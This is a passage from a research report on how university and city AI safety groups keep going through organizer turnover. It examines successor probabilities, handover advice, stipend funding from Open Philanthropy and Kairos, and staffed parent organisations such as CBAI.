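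The field's incentives also draw people away from organizing. *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) argues that research roles often bring higher status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers than founding an organization does. Volunteer organizers have even less to gain than founders. *Building the field of AI safety* similarly observes that field-building loses most people with the right skills to research and policy.

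A group's own targets can make organizers harder to replace. The founders of the Canadian group wanted at least four people to be working on AI safety within two years as a result of the group. A target like this gives organizers a reason to help a promising member find a research post, but not to ask that person to run the group next year.

A group's structure may also matter. Tillmann (2022), in *Call for action for German university groups*, suggests that students commit more firmly when they hold an elected post, partly because they can put it on their CV. Many German student networks instead let everyone take part in decisions without doing any of the work. Tillmann was writing about EA groups and had little confidence in this explanation, but if correct, it would help explain why a group with many interested people can have no one to lead it.

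There is some evidence against a strong selection effect. In the United States, Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that their group placed at least 15 members in AI safety roles in one academic year. Nine people wrote the retrospective, so the group still had people willing to work on it, at least that year. The committee of Oxford's current group is also full of people who do research or other work in the field. Success may bring in enough new members to replace those who leave. No one appears to have tested this by comparing how many researchers each group produces with how many organizers it keeps.

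### How many possible successors does a group need?

Many groups have very few people who could take over when an organizer leaves. Tillmann estimated that German EA student groups had about 2.5 organizers each and wrote that it was "not uncommon" for such groups to die. EA Germany's strategy for 2023 gives about 50 volunteer organizers in 25 student and city groups, or about two per group.

An invented example shows why numbers matter. Suppose that a group needs a new leader every year and that each eligible member has a 20% chance of agreeing to do it. An eligible member is someone who knows enough to lead and will still be in town next year. If the members decide independently, the chance that at least one of *n* eligible members agrees is:

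1 − 0.8^*n*

With five eligible members the chance is 67%, and with ten it is 89%. The chance of lasting through three yearly changes in a row is about 30% with five members (0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67) and 71% with ten. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Assumption | 5 members, one change | 10 members, one change | 5 members, three changes | 10 members, three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
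| Each has a 20% chance of agreeing | 67% | 89% | 30% | 71% |
| Each has a 10% chance of agreeing | 41% | 65% | 7% | 28% |
| 20% chance each, but the group needs two people | 26% | 62% | 2% | 24% |
| 40% chance each in good years, none in bad years | 46% | 50% | 10% | 12% |

The selection effect could produce the 10% case. If a group grows from five eligible members to ten, but its members are half as willing to organize as before, the group is no more likely to find a replacement organizer.

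The last row drops the assumption that members decide independently. Each member's average chance of agreeing to lead is still 20%, but half of the years are good and half are bad for all members at once. Everyone may have exams at the same time, or a popular fellowship may take several people. In a bad year nobody agrees, however large the group is, so doubling its membership raises the chance of finding a leader only from 46% to 50%.

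Members' influence on one another can also help the group. The Oxford leader agreed to take the role because nobody else seemed willing, and a group with someone like that is less likely to be left without a leader than the formula implies. However, that leader may be unhappy in the role.

A commenter on Tillmann's post described how small EA groups get stuck: with few members, most of the work falls to one or two organizers, who lose motivation when hardly anyone comes and then put in less time. A group that barely finds a successor this year may therefore have fewer than five eligible members next year.

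Real groups seem to do better than the example with five members. If each of the six Dutch groups had needed a new leader twice between November 2023 and March 2026, the chance that all six found one both times would have been under 1% with five eligible members each, and about 26% with ten. All six were still running. A co-author of the 2020 survey likewise saw little sign that many EA groups disappeared from year to year. Either these groups had more people to choose from, their members were more willing to lead, or their leaders stayed for more than a year.

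There is evidence for two of these explanations in Groningen. According to a CV from about 2024, Postmus co-founded the group in November 2022, was still one of its directors, and led a team of more than ten students. But succession can be hard even with a large team, as it was for the Canadian group, which had a leadership team of 12. The Rotterdam group, now inactive, had a board of six and six further committees in 2022, when Tillmann held it up as an example to German groups. Finding a volunteer is not enough either, because a successor has to be the right person and needs training.

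### Does distance from a hub make losses worse?

Losing an organizer to a job probably hurts a group more when the job is far away. A London organizer who takes a job in the city can still help the group in the evenings, but an organizer from Uppsala who takes the same job has to leave their group. According to the Zurich proposal for *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination*, Britain has also made it much harder for other Europeans to travel to London and work there. This could keep some organizers on the continent, or send them to California instead.

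Oxford is about an hour from London by train, and being this close helps students work in AI safety without giving up their group. OAISI's president was a second-year undergraduate who also worked on AI safety investments, and a first-year committee member had already done contract work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. But the earlier Oxford group was short of willing leaders despite being just as close to London, and its location may have made research jobs more tempting.

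Groups far from any hub, such as those in Groningen and Bergen, have also lasted. The directory does not record why organizers left, so we can't tell from it whether remote groups lose more of them. Distance does not explain every loss, since ENAIS, which works across the continent, has also lost its director.

Organizers who leave one group sometimes go on to help another. Patrik Bartak used to help coordinate the Delft group, where the work included leading reading groups and an introductory course. Bartak now concentrates on technical research but also advises AI Safety Amsterdam, drawing on lessons from Delft. Amsterdam's directors gained an adviser who had already done much of their job, although Delft still lost a coordinator and an adviser doesn't take over the weekly work. Amsterdam and Delft are less than an hour and a half apart, so this example may not apply to organizers who move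 to another country.

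## What does a good handover consist of, and does it work?

Most student organizers know roughly when they will graduate, so their groups can prepare for their departure. The most thorough advice on preparing comes from Antonio, who studied leadership changes in early 2024 as a part-time contractor for the Centre for Effective Altruism's university groups team. *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been up To?* (CEA Groups Team, 2024) describes incomplete handovers as a common problem that regularly holds groups back in the long term.

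Antonio spent two months interviewing organizers of EA student groups and collecting impressions from the mentors who advise them, then averaged their views into a set of recommendations. He is moderately confident in the recommendations, but less so in those about handover than in those about finding a successor. Because the study had no comparison group, it shows what experienced organizers believe about leadership changes, but not whether groups that follow the advice do better. The study covers only EA groups, though *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* also recommends a succession plan with clear documentation.

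### Where leadership changes go wrong

Antonio describes four common failures. In some groups, nobody anticipates the need for a successor. The leader assumes that the keenest members will take over, or talks to members too rarely to know who might want to. Other leaders have a successor in mind but overestimate that person's motivation and learn of the person's other plans too late. Some groups choose a good successor but train them badly, by rushing or leaving no room for the new leader's own ideas.

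Finally, a group can follow general advice and ignore its own bottleneck. Antonio gives the example of a university where many students go abroad in the spring of their third year, so a group there has to start looking for a leader earlier than groups elsewhere.

Turker's *10 mistakes I made during our uni group succession* shows that a leader can take succession very seriously and still make several of these mistakes. Turker founded a vegan club and an EA group, apparently at Koç University in Istanbul. The original plan for the vegan club was to leave about ten motivated volunteers with good systems and let them run it together. Turker came to think this could not work without someone to take the first step, motivate the others and hand out tasks.

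Turker then settled on one candidate, who was responsible but worried about her studies and did not want to be visible. Afraid of having nobody else, Turker kept encouraging her and stopped looking for alternatives, but never told her she was supposed to become the next president. She eventually left the club, and a friend of a friend who had not been involved before took over. Even then, Turker went on calling meetings, drafting plans and fixing whatever went wrong, so the other volunteers still saw Turker as the leader.

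The club survived, and the handover of the EA group went much more smoothly. In both groups the new leader was more comfortable taking over because there was already a team of volunteers to rely on. This is one founder's account, but asking the candidate early and openly whether they would like to lead is part of the remedy and takes almost no effort.

### How to hand over gradually

Antonio's rule of thumb is to start planning for a successor 12 to 18 months before fully stepping down. The leader begins by getting to know members who are curious but not yet deeply involved, and talks to them about why running a group is worthwhile. Once someone agrees to take over, the leader hands over one part of the job at a time, such as the introductory course or the weekly meeting. The two meet at a fixed time each week and do the work side by side. By the leader's last term, they should only advise.

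The main organizer of Yale's EA group traditionally spends all of their last year in an advisory role, according to *Student groups should prioritize succession planning*. Antonio thinks organizers often focus on logistics and so neglect time spent working together, which may be what keeps the new leader motivated. He also warns against spending too long designing committees. An outside mentor can help a leader notice such mistakes, and some grant programmes pay for one.

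oikos International's *organize HANDOVERS*, a guide for the local chapters of a student network on sustainability, has a much shorter timetable. The old team starts the conversation at least a month before the semester ends and sees that the chapter elects or appoints a new one. The two teams hold two or three joint meetings, and the former leaders then act as mentors for two or three months. The guide's authors add that support should not turn into control, which was Turker's difficulty.

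The two timetables differ partly because Antonio's includes the search for a successor, while most of the oikos timetable comes after one has been chosen. oikos also recommends that new members help with tasks all year, so an incoming team may already know some of the work. Neither source gives evidence that its timing works better.

### The timetable on a two-year master's degree

Antonio's timetable suits a four-year bachelor's degree, but many European organizers are master's students. A student who starts a two-year degree in September 2026 and graduates at the end of June 2028 would have to start looking for a successor 12 to 18 months before graduating, between January and summer 2027. Even if they took over the group on their first day, they would have led it for only four to ten months by then. If they took the introductory course first and became leader in September 2027, they would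 have to start looking for a successor before taking over.

The table applies the same rule to other degrees, assuming that each begins in September and that the leader stays until it ends.

| Degree | Length in months | When the search should start |
|---|---|---|
| One-year master's | 10 | 2 to 8 months before arrival |
| Two-year master's | 22 | 4 to 10 months after arrival |
| Three-year bachelor's | 34 | 16 to 22 months after arrival |
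| Four-year bachelor's | 46 | 28 to 34 months after arrival |
| Four-year doctorate | 48 | 30 to 36 months after arrival |

These dates could be earlier. If "leaving" means stepping back to advise in the last term, our master's student leaves the post in February 2028, and the search could have to start as early as August 2026, a month before the degree begins.

The student may also have trouble finding a successor. Classmates who started in September 2026 will graduate at the same time, and the next master's students arrive in September 2027, after the search should have begun. In spring 2027, only bachelor's students, doctoral students and staff could take over and still be at the university in autumn 2028. A group of only master's students therefore cannot follow the advice as Antonio wrote it.

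Such a group could use a compressed version. The leader meets the new students in September 2027, gives several of them parts of the work during the autumn, and steps back in February 2028 to write a thesis. One of those students then leads until February 2029 and hands over to someone who arrived in September 2028. Each leader serves one year, after about five months in the group, and has the spring term to practise before the busy weeks of September, when most newcomers join.

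Under this schedule, if nobody suitable joins in one autumn, the leader has to run the group while writing a thesis, or the group lapses. Transition Network's *Succession for Long Term Success*, a guide for local environmental groups, passes on a recommendation to start looking for a deputy as soon as one takes on a role, and a master's student has no other time to look.

Doctoral students have more time for a handover. On a four-year doctorate, a student can join in the first year, lead for the next two and advise in the fourth, so the search for a successor does not have to start until the third. But the organizers of the 13 university groups found graduate students hard to attract, and some suggested offering them a leadership or mentoring role straight away. Permanent staff do not graduate, and *Building a local community of practice in scientific programming for life scientists* lists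 inviting them as one remedy for constant turnover. A lecturer may not want to run a weekly reading group, but could look after its contacts and vouch for it to the university.

Another option is to have several leaders who leave at different times. *Ten simple rules for creating a global network in computational biology* recommends overlapping terms in which former officers train the new ones. *Snowmass Early Career* (2022) describes how young physicists organised themselves into many small groups for a planning exercise in American particle physics. Most groups had two or three leaders, who served terms of about three months and left one at a time. The drawback was that the leadership changed roughly every month.

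If *k* leaders each serve for *T* months and start at even intervals, one of them leaves every *T*/*k* months. With two co-leaders who each serve for a year, one would leave every six months, and the one who stays would always have half a year's experience. But the group would need twice as many willing people as it would with a single leader. The physicists had more than 250 nominees, and no student group for AI safety can count on that many.

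At the Oxford AI Safety Initiative, a president studying for a master's degree works alongside a programme manager. The group says the manager handles operations and community building. If the two leave in different years, the one who stays can train the other's replacement.

### What has to change hands

Student unions and networks publish checklists for handovers, and the lists largely agree. The most detailed ones here are British, from Imperial College Union and from Durham SU's *How To Successfully Handover to Your New Exec Team*. Adapted to an AI safety group, they come to roughly this:

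- **Passwords and accounts:** The new leader needs access to the email, website, social media, chat workspace and shared files. oikos recommends a shared password manager, and shared folders instead of private ones from the first day.
- **Mailing lists:** A new administrator needs both the password and administrator rights, as SRCF, a student-run computing service, explains in its guide for societies. Without them, the group may have hundreds of subscribers whom it cannot easily write to.
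- **Money:** This includes the budget, unpaid receipts, grant conditions and any contracts with sponsors.
- **University registration:** At Durham, the outgoing committee files a form to confirm that the group will continue and to name the new committee.
- **Rooms:** The successor should know which rooms suit which events, how early to book them and who has the right to do so.
- **Contacts:** A personal introduction to lecturers, speakers and funders is better than a list of addresses.
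- **Course materials:** These are the session plans, application forms and feedback from earlier rounds.
- **Reasons for past decisions:** oikos suggests keeping a running log of decisions and a record of what failed as well as what worked.

The students restarting the AI safety group at the University of Pennsylvania were still missing several of these items. Legal and financial duties can cause more serious trouble. *A Node on the Constellation* (2025) is a study of feminist makerspaces, which are shared workshops run by their members. In the spaces that closed after a few years, the founders had commonly left soon after the opening, and new members had to take over the responsibilities of a board of directors without knowing what a board does. This finding is relevant to groups that register as associations, though a reading group without a bank account has far fewer such duties.

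The reasons for past decisions are the easiest part of a handover to forget. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, the founders of the group at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Canada write that it began with a broad definition of AI safety that included bias and deepfakes. Most people who joined cared mainly about present-day harms, and those worried about extinction were always a minority. The founders later narrowed the programmes to extreme risks. A successor who inherited only the latest course plan might broaden the programmes again to attract more people, without knowing that the group had already tried this.

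A drop in applications can be misleading in the same way. The UBC group received 58 applications for its introductory course in the autumn and 26 in the second term, but the founders had heard from other groups that a drop is normal at that time of year.

### Official club or informal group?

The UBC founders decided to start their group in 2024, shortly before the last year of their degrees. Looking for successors 12 to 18 months before they left would have meant starting the search at about the time they had the idea for the group, or earlier.

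They advise others to talk one-to-one with the most engaged members to check whether they are interested in the work and suited to it. Every team member should then document their own role thoroughly before the academic year ends. They also regret not holding a social event to mark the handover. One of the founders spent the second term on a fellowship in London, which turned out to be useful practice for the handover. Other people took on more responsibility and each programme got its own lead. Most of these leads needed little supervision.

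Their decision not to register as a university club is harder to judge. It left them struggling to book rooms, so they advise others to do whatever it takes to secure good venues early, for example by befriending professors, writing to the managers of student residences or finding students with special booking rights. These are personal favours, so the group may lose the room when the organizer who knows the professor graduates, whereas an official club's booking rights belong to the club.

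Official status can also help after a group lapses. According to *Committee Handovers*, from York's students' union (YUSU), if a committee finds nobody to take over, the union puts the activity up for adoption. It still asks the departing committee to write a handover document so that a later committee can restart the group. An informal group usually has no institution to keep such a document.

On the other hand, a new leader might miss the yearly paperwork. A group can also delay deciding whether to register. *Ten simple rules for success as a trainee-led outreach organization* (Blanc, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of students and postdocs in Chicago who teach programming in schools. The group relied on a professor's discretionary funds for several years and only recently became a recognised student organisation, which gave it access to more funding and support. For an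 AI safety group that expects to change leaders every year, early registration seems worth the paperwork if the university offers rooms in return.

### What a written guide can transfer

Documents work best for tasks that a group repeats in much the same form. The Yale group uses templates in a task-management program for events such as retreats, and these save a great deal of time, according to the advice on succession planning. The Chicago group keeps an onboarding document for new teams about its systems and procedures, and Blanc and colleagues publish a template. Antonio produced a meeting template for planning succession and a trial version of an onboarding template for student groups.

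The Yale author sees little use in writing down what organizers learn only by doing the work. For example, the session plans for the UBC group's technical course are easy to copy, but its teacher was a doctoral student who had taken part in an AI safety research programme and worked through the exercises beforehand. The teacher thinks a facilitator does not have to be an active researcher, but should at least have completed the exercises and know the programming tools well. A successor who had the plans but lacked those skills would have to find another teacher or drop the course.

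A handover document can also lead a new leader to copy too much. The former leader of Oxford's group kept the previous year's plan, partly because they assumed cleverer people had already worked out how to run such a group, and now regrets it. Few approaches had been tried anywhere, so a different one might have worked better. Even if the old plan was right, designing a new one would have given the leader a sense of ownership and more energy for the work. The leader suggests asking organizers elsewhere for criticism, or imagining that the year has gone badly and working out why.

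The UBC founders' successors were planning to change more. They wanted to add a project to every course, list the skills that competitive research programmes expect, and hold monthly dinners with people in Vancouver who work in the field. These plans respond to the founders' finding that many students were interested but few went on to work on AI safety. A handover document that records disappointing results like this helps new leaders see what to improve, rather than mainly repeat the previous timetable.

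### Do groups with a plan last longer?

There is no published evidence that these handover practices work. Nobody appears to have compared groups that had a written succession plan with groups that did not, in AI safety or EA. The CEA Groups Team spent about a third of one full-time post evaluating its own work in 2023–24, but its review has no results for Antonio's templates, which were still new. The Yale author believes that planning makes a group less likely to fizzle out, and credits the group's advisory year with increasing its capacity, but gives no figures.

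Individual successes don't prove that careful handovers work either. *Onboarding Strategy for EA Groups*, written by the founder of a university group, reports that the group had a new president within two years, with four other board members and three moderators running six rounds of the introductory course. The founder credits gradual onboarding. But a group with that many helpers would probably have found a new president anyway, and founders whose groups collapsed after a careful handover have less reason to write about it.

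A simple survey would have a similar problem. Organizers who have time to write a plan probably also have more helpers and better-attended meetings, so their groups would last longer even if the plan did nothing. A fair test would have to assign plans at random, and there are hardly enough groups for one. The CEA team accepted 66 groups into its mentoring programme in autumn 2024. Suppose that 20% of groups without a plan lapse within a year, and that a plan cuts this to 10%. If 33 groups had a plan and 33 did not, we would expect three or four groups with a plan to lapse and six or seven without one, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 200 groups in each half.

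The case for planning therefore rests on how little effort it takes and on the fairly specific failures that organizers describe. Passing on a password takes minutes, while recovering it from someone who graduated two years ago can take months. The case for starting 12 to 18 months ahead is weaker, because starting that early requires much more work from a volunteer and the advice is based on the same impressions.

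## Does paying organizers keep a group going?

*Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024) describes surveys which found that stipends led student organizers to work more hours, and that some would not have organized without the money. But nobody appears to have compared how long funded and unfunded groups last. A stipend can give organizers time for teaching, or for the long handovers that Antonio recommends, but student organizers still leave when they graduate.

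### From Open Philanthropy to Kairos

Until 2022, students who wanted pay for organizing could apply to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA then ended its paid programme at selected universities and referred organizers to Open Philanthropy, as it explains in *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming*. The EA Infrastructure Fund also referred applicants to Open Philanthropy in *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding*.

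Open Philanthropy's new University Organizer Fellowship paid both students and non-students, and funded AI safety groups as well as EA groups. In August 2022, Bergal and Zabel reported in *AMA announcing Open Phil's University Group Organizer* that they had offered money to 47 of the 78 organizers they had evaluated. They were somewhat more lenient with groups far from any hub, partly because a better organizer was unlikely to appear there for several years.

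Under its later terms, Open Philanthropy typically gave undergraduates $21–27 an hour in the United States and £15–19 in Britain. Other part-time organizers received $25–32 or £18–23, and rates elsewhere depended partly on the cost of living. Most recipients worked 15 hours a week or less. An American undergraduate who worked ten hours a week for 30 weeks would have received $6,300 to $8,100. From 2022 to April 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.9 million for organizers.

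The fellowship did not include a mentor. CEA offered mentoring separately through its Organizer Support Program. According to the CEA Groups Team, the program paid no stipend in 2023 and had just admitted a few AI safety groups. In *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, Covarrubias (2023) planned to move this work to an independent organisation as the Fieldbuilder Support Program, which Kairos later ran. AI safety organizers therefore got money and advice from different organisations until Pathfinder began providing both in July 2025. Open Philanthropy explained that organizers had benefited from more active support than it could give.

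| Period | Who funded AI safety groups | Who mentored them | Who could receive a stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 to end of 2024 | Open Philanthropy | CEA, then Kairos | Undergraduates, graduate students and non-students |
| January to July 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Kairos | Graduate students and full-time non-students |
| Since July 2025 | Kairos | Kairos | Graduate students |

### How Pathfinder works

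Pathfinder accepts students anywhere in the world who help lead a university AI safety group or plan to found one. They must know enough to explain the main risks to a beginner. For autumn 2026, applications closed on 28 July and the programme began on 7 August. Each organizer must apply individually, and Pathfinder recommends that all of a group's main organizers apply.

Kairos pairs each fellow with a mentor, who has typically organized a university group for at least a year. Under the 2025 terms in Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*, the two had hour-long weekly calls for three weeks, then met monthly or bimonthly. The mentor comments on the fellow's plans and helps with problems, which could include finding a successor. Fellows can also attend workshops, talk to other organizers and use a library of articles on running a group.

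The programme pays for group costs such as food, speakers, publicity, conference travel and computing power. Kairos said at the launch that it would fund groups at levels similar to Open Philanthropy's. In 2025 Open Philanthropy said groups usually requested $2,000 to $10,000 a year. Most groups get a spending card through their fiscal sponsor, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). A group with its own legal entity receives a grant instead. An official university club does not count as a legal entity, but a registered German association presumably would.

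Graduate students can also apply for a personal stipend. These normally include master's students, so many European organizers should be eligible. However, on Kairos' spring 2026 form, *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, applicants must state how many graduate organizers will work at least 15 hours a week. If this is the minimum for a stipend, few volunteers would qualify. It comes to about 65 hours a month, while the median organizer in the 2020 survey of EA groups worked ten.

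Experienced organizers who don't need a mentor can apply to Kairos for a support grant at any time, with a budget for the next semester or academic year. *Pathfinder Support Grants* promises a decision within a month. Applicants must normally have taken part in Pathfinder or its predecessor, but groups in "exceptional circumstances" can also get money quickly this way. Kairos does not define the term, though it might cover the sudden loss of a leader.

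Under these rules, when a leader leaves, a successor who has never been in Pathfinder will usually have to apply for the mentored programme, even if the group has had funding for years. It therefore helps if a younger organizer joins Pathfinder before the leader goes, but few groups seem to do this. In autumn 2025, Pathfinder had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos' *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale*. Since there were only 14 more fellows than universities, at least 37 of the universities had a single fellow.

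Kairos does not break these figures down by country, so the European share is unknown. Pathfinder's website quotes organizers from Turin, Oxford and Durham, so at least some participants have been European. Kairos does not seem to have published the size of any later round.

### Why undergraduates lost their stipends

Rose, who works at Open Philanthropy, called the decision to stop paying undergraduates "tough and non-obvious". In the surveys, funded organizers said that stipends had increased their motivation, effectiveness and hours. The average effect was "not enormous", but it was large enough to matter. Organizers also said that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves were reluctant to mention them. Undergraduates in other student groups are rarely paid for part-time organizing. Rose did not want organizers to have to defend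 their pay while already discussing unusual ideas.

Open Philanthropy kept the stipends for graduate students. Paying them is less unusual, and Rose thought they generally give up more valuable work to organize. The announcement originally omitted this distinction, and Rose corrected it in January 2025.

The surveys are the best available evidence on pay, but Rose gives no figures from them, and organizers were judging their own work for Open Philanthropy, which paid them. The organizers also complained about how stipends looked on campus, which suggests that they weren't just trying to please the funder.

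In the comments on Rose's post, Habryka argued that if stipends are good value, dropping them to look frugal would waste money and force a group that promotes cost-effectiveness to explain why its funder had compromised on it. David T replied that paid organizers may do more work without being worth the extra cost, and that pay can undermine a group that recruits people by appealing to their altruism. Another commenter, Jason, proposed a compromise of paying ordinary campus wages to students in financial need.

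Financial need was also the main issue in the comments on the Centre for Effective Altruism's *What do Open Philanthropy's recent changes mean*. Weronika, the only organizer of an EA group, had expected to need a job to cover living costs and did not think it possible to work while studying and running the group. A grant from Open Philanthropy solved the problem. Weronika feared that without such grants some groups would close and only well-off students could lead the others.

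Another commenter cited a 2024 survey in which 56% of full-time British undergraduates had paid jobs, working an average of 14.5 hours a week. The commenter estimated that an ordinary student committee takes two to five hours a week, which is easier to fit around a job. A third commenter suspected that most applicants wanted a reward for their work and didn't need the money to live on. Nobody in the discussion knew how many organizers were in Weronika's position. But a group with one organizer who needs an income is especially likely to lapse, so a stipend may matter more there than the average effect suggests.

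### How AI Safety Berlin manages without Pathfinder

City groups led by people with jobs cannot join Pathfinder. In early 2025, AI Safety Berlin said it was unfunded and open to funding but not actively looking for it, according to the message Gergő passed on.

The group has since found enough money for desks. In about early 2026, it offered visitors a free day in a coworking space, and discounts and sponsorships if they wanted to rent a desk there, according to AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @Machwerk*. By about September, AI Safety Berlin was renting desks in a different space and again letting visitors work there free. Four organizers signed the invitation. They have not stated publicly where the money comes from or whether anyone is paid, so Berlin can't be counted as a group that lasted without any funding. It has kept its running costs low, though, for example by having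 visitors buy their own lunch.

### What money can and cannot change

A stipend can replace the wages from a student job, which frees hours for the group. It may also make an organizer more reliable, because they have agreed to do a certain amount of work. Oxford's former leader disliked giving dull tasks to fellow students who had never agreed to have a boss. It would probably have been easier to ask a paid organizer to book rooms and keep attendance lists. However, Open Philanthropy's recipients were not its employees and generally received their stipends as a lump sum.

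Pay could also make it easier to find the next leader. In the earlier invented example, a group with five eligible members, each with a 20% chance of agreeing to lead, has a 67% chance of finding someone. Suppose a stipend raises each member's chance to 30%. The group's chance is then:

1 − 0.7^5 = 83%

Three more eligible members would have the same effect, since 1 − 0.8^8 is also 83%. But Pathfinder's rules allow stipends only for graduate students. If two of the five are graduate students, and only they become more willing, the group's chance rises to 75%.

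The stipend makes no difference if all the members graduate in the same summer, because nobody is eligible. It also cannot extend a student's residence permit. Kairos said BERI might hire graduate organizers as contractors or employees, which could be a problem for non-EU students whose permits restrict paid work.

A part-time stipend also cannot compete with a full-time job in AI safety, though a full salary might. Open Philanthropy at one time offered $60,000 to $95,000 a year to full-time organizers in the United States who were not undergraduates. Bergal and Zabel also announced a two-year fellowship worth more than $100,000 a year, partly to make organizing a more attractive career. Neither the salary nor the fellowship would necessarily have kept an organizer who wanted to do research.

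### One funder, short grants and displaced volunteers

Depending on a single funder can worry even organizers whose applications succeed. Allgaier, who now helps run AI Safety Berlin, was director of EA Germany until 2022. CEA approved all of Allgaier's funding applications between 2019 and 2022, but Allgaier still found it hard at times that an organisation serving about 500 active members depended on one foundation, whose constraints might differ from the organisation's.

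A funder's internal problems can also interrupt payments to groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Important announcement for groups pause of grant payouts* describes how CEA stopped payments to EA groups while Effective Ventures, its parent organisation, closed down its grantmaking systems.

However, a specialist funder can give groups more attention. Rose argued that university groups take a lot of energy to fund well, and that CEA knew the EA groups better than Open Philanthropy did because it also mentored them. The same reasoning supports Kairos's combined programme. Each time a large funder withdrew, it directed groups to a replacement, though the undergraduates who lost their stipends did not get them back from Kairos. Bergal and Zabel thought that several strong organisations would make support for student groups more robust. A group can reduce the risk of depending on a funder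 by spending grants on food and retreats, which it can do without for a term, rather than on work that has to continue.

Short grants can also leave gaps in funding. Lectures at German universities usually start in October, so a group that chooses its new leader then has already missed Pathfinder's July deadline. If the leader is new to the programme, the group may have to wait for the next round or ask for a support grant as an exceptional case. Experienced organizers can apply all year and ask for a full academic year's budget, but they may also have to wait. For spring 2026, Kairos promised to process applications received by 23 November no later than 2 February, about ten weeks after that date.

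Pay might also drive out volunteers. If one organizer receives a stipend, the others may start leaving the work to that person, and nobody may want to do it for free once the money stops. No published work has measured this in AI safety groups. Rose's surveys found embarrassment about stipends, which is a different problem. Bergal and Zabel worried that money would attract people who cared less about the work and might leave abruptly for a better-paid job. However, they had also heard of promising people who chose other work because of low pay, so relying on volunteers loses organizers too.

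### A stipend or a permanent organisation?

The AI safety group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the United States has a paid parent organisation, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI). The group, MIT AI Alignment, shares the abbreviation MAIA with the lapsed Munich group. It began in 2022 and has a student director and board. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds it. CBAI also supports Harvard's group. Four people founded CBAI to support AI safety research and outreach around Boston, and they were already working with both student groups when they announced it.

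Students lead the AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT, while staff at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) do much of the work that would otherwise have to be handed over every year. In early 2026 CBAI advertised for a part-time associate to run the office and organize event logistics. Another advert, Teal's *Workshops and Events Lead*, is for someone to run the two groups' workshops. CBAI holds five of these a year, with about 40 participants each, and wants to hold eight. When a student director graduates, the office stays open and the next workshop can still go ahead, without the new director having to learn in the first month how to book a venue for 40 people.

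Funding a group's operating costs takes far more money than paying a stipend. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building* lists several grants, including $1,170,000 for the two groups' operating costs. At the old American stipend rates, that grant would have paid between 144 and 185 undergraduates for ten hours a week over an academic year. A funder could reach every university group in Europe with that many stipends, but each would last only until its recipient left.

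MIT AI Alignment now has more than 300 active members, who can use its office at any hour. CBAI doesn't deserve all the credit, since MIT has an unusually large number of students interested in AI. The arrangement also moves some of the risk from the students to CBAI, which needs grants and can lose staff too. A permanent office would be hard to justify for a small European group, but several universities in one city could share a part-time employee. The dormant student group in Budapest shows that even this might not be enough.

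### Looking for founders

Stipends and staff don't help at a university where nobody has thought of starting a group. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, looks for students who could start one. Kairos does not have the capacity to search for them systematically. According to the initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, only 37 of the top 100 American universities have a group.

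The AI Safety Seeding Initiative asks people to refer students who might make good group founders, then talks to those students and gives them initial support so that they can go on to Pathfinder. The initiative's founders think students hesitate because it is frightening to become "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone, and because starting a group takes a lot of time and the most suitable students tend to be busy. The initiative therefore wants to offer strategic advice and do some of the organizing itself, using its own team or volunteers from other groups. This extra help could be useful to undergraduates, who cannot get a stipend for their time.

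The initiative began with the United States, and all 36 universities on its priority list are American. One is the University of Pennsylvania, where Hazem and galchen2 thank the initiative for pushing them to restart the AI safety group. The initiative now accepts suggestions from other countries and expects to expand. If it does, Würzburg and Uppsala, where groups have lapsed, would be obvious candidates. There is no record yet of a group in continental Europe starting or restarting with its help, and it is too early to know whether the groups it starts will find a second leader.

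### Do funded groups last longer?

Open Philanthropy's case for paying organizers was mostly about how good a group could become, so a stipend could be justified on those grounds without making any group last longer. Bergal and Zabel argued that it would be worth raising pay from $20 to $35 an hour if this made a group five percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than average. For someone who works ten hours a week for 30 weeks a year, the raise costs $4,500 a year, which implies that a very strong group is worth at least $90,000 a year more than an average one ($4,500 ÷ 0.05).

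A Brazilian organizer quoted on Pathfinder's website thought that their group would not exist without the programme. But programmes choose favourable quotations for their websites, and this organizer did not separate the effect of the money from that of the mentoring.

The list of places where Open Philanthropy supported organizers between 2022 and 2024 allows a very rough check of whether paid groups last. It includes more than 30 universities and groups in continental Europe, but rarely shows whether the money went to an AI safety group or an EA group. Two entries clearly match groups in the directory. In March 2026, the Groningen group was very active and Positive Impact Society Erasmus in Rotterdam was inactive. Uppsala University is also on the list, but the grant there may have gone to a different group from the one that lapsed. The Tilburg group was still active, although Tilburg is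 not on the list.

Open Philanthropy expected most undergraduate stipends to run until summer 2025, and the Rotterdam group's label changed within about a year of that date. This may be a coincidence. There is no record of whether anyone in the group still had a stipend when the label changed, or of how much of the grant had gone to work on AI safety.

A change in Open Philanthropy's rules offers a way to test whether pay keeps groups going. Undergraduate organizers lost their stipends in 2025, while graduate students kept theirs. If undergraduate-led groups then began to lapse more often and graduate-led groups did not, the loss of pay would be a likely cause. This test is fairer than comparing the organizers Open Philanthropy funded with those it turned down, because it tried to fund the better organizers, whose groups might have lasted longer anyway. Kairos may already have some of the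 data, since it collects organizers' roles, hours and expected graduation dates on its application form and asks for permission to share them for research on funding. Someone would still have to find out which groups were running a year later.

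## Can a national coordinator carry groups through a change of organizers?

A national organisation that coordinates local groups can keep operating while one of them has no leader. The best evidence that this helps comes from the Netherlands, where an EA organisation with two paid directors reports that most of its university groups changed leaders successfully in 2025. Coordinators for AI safety groups are newer, and several were short of time and money when they began, like the groups they support.

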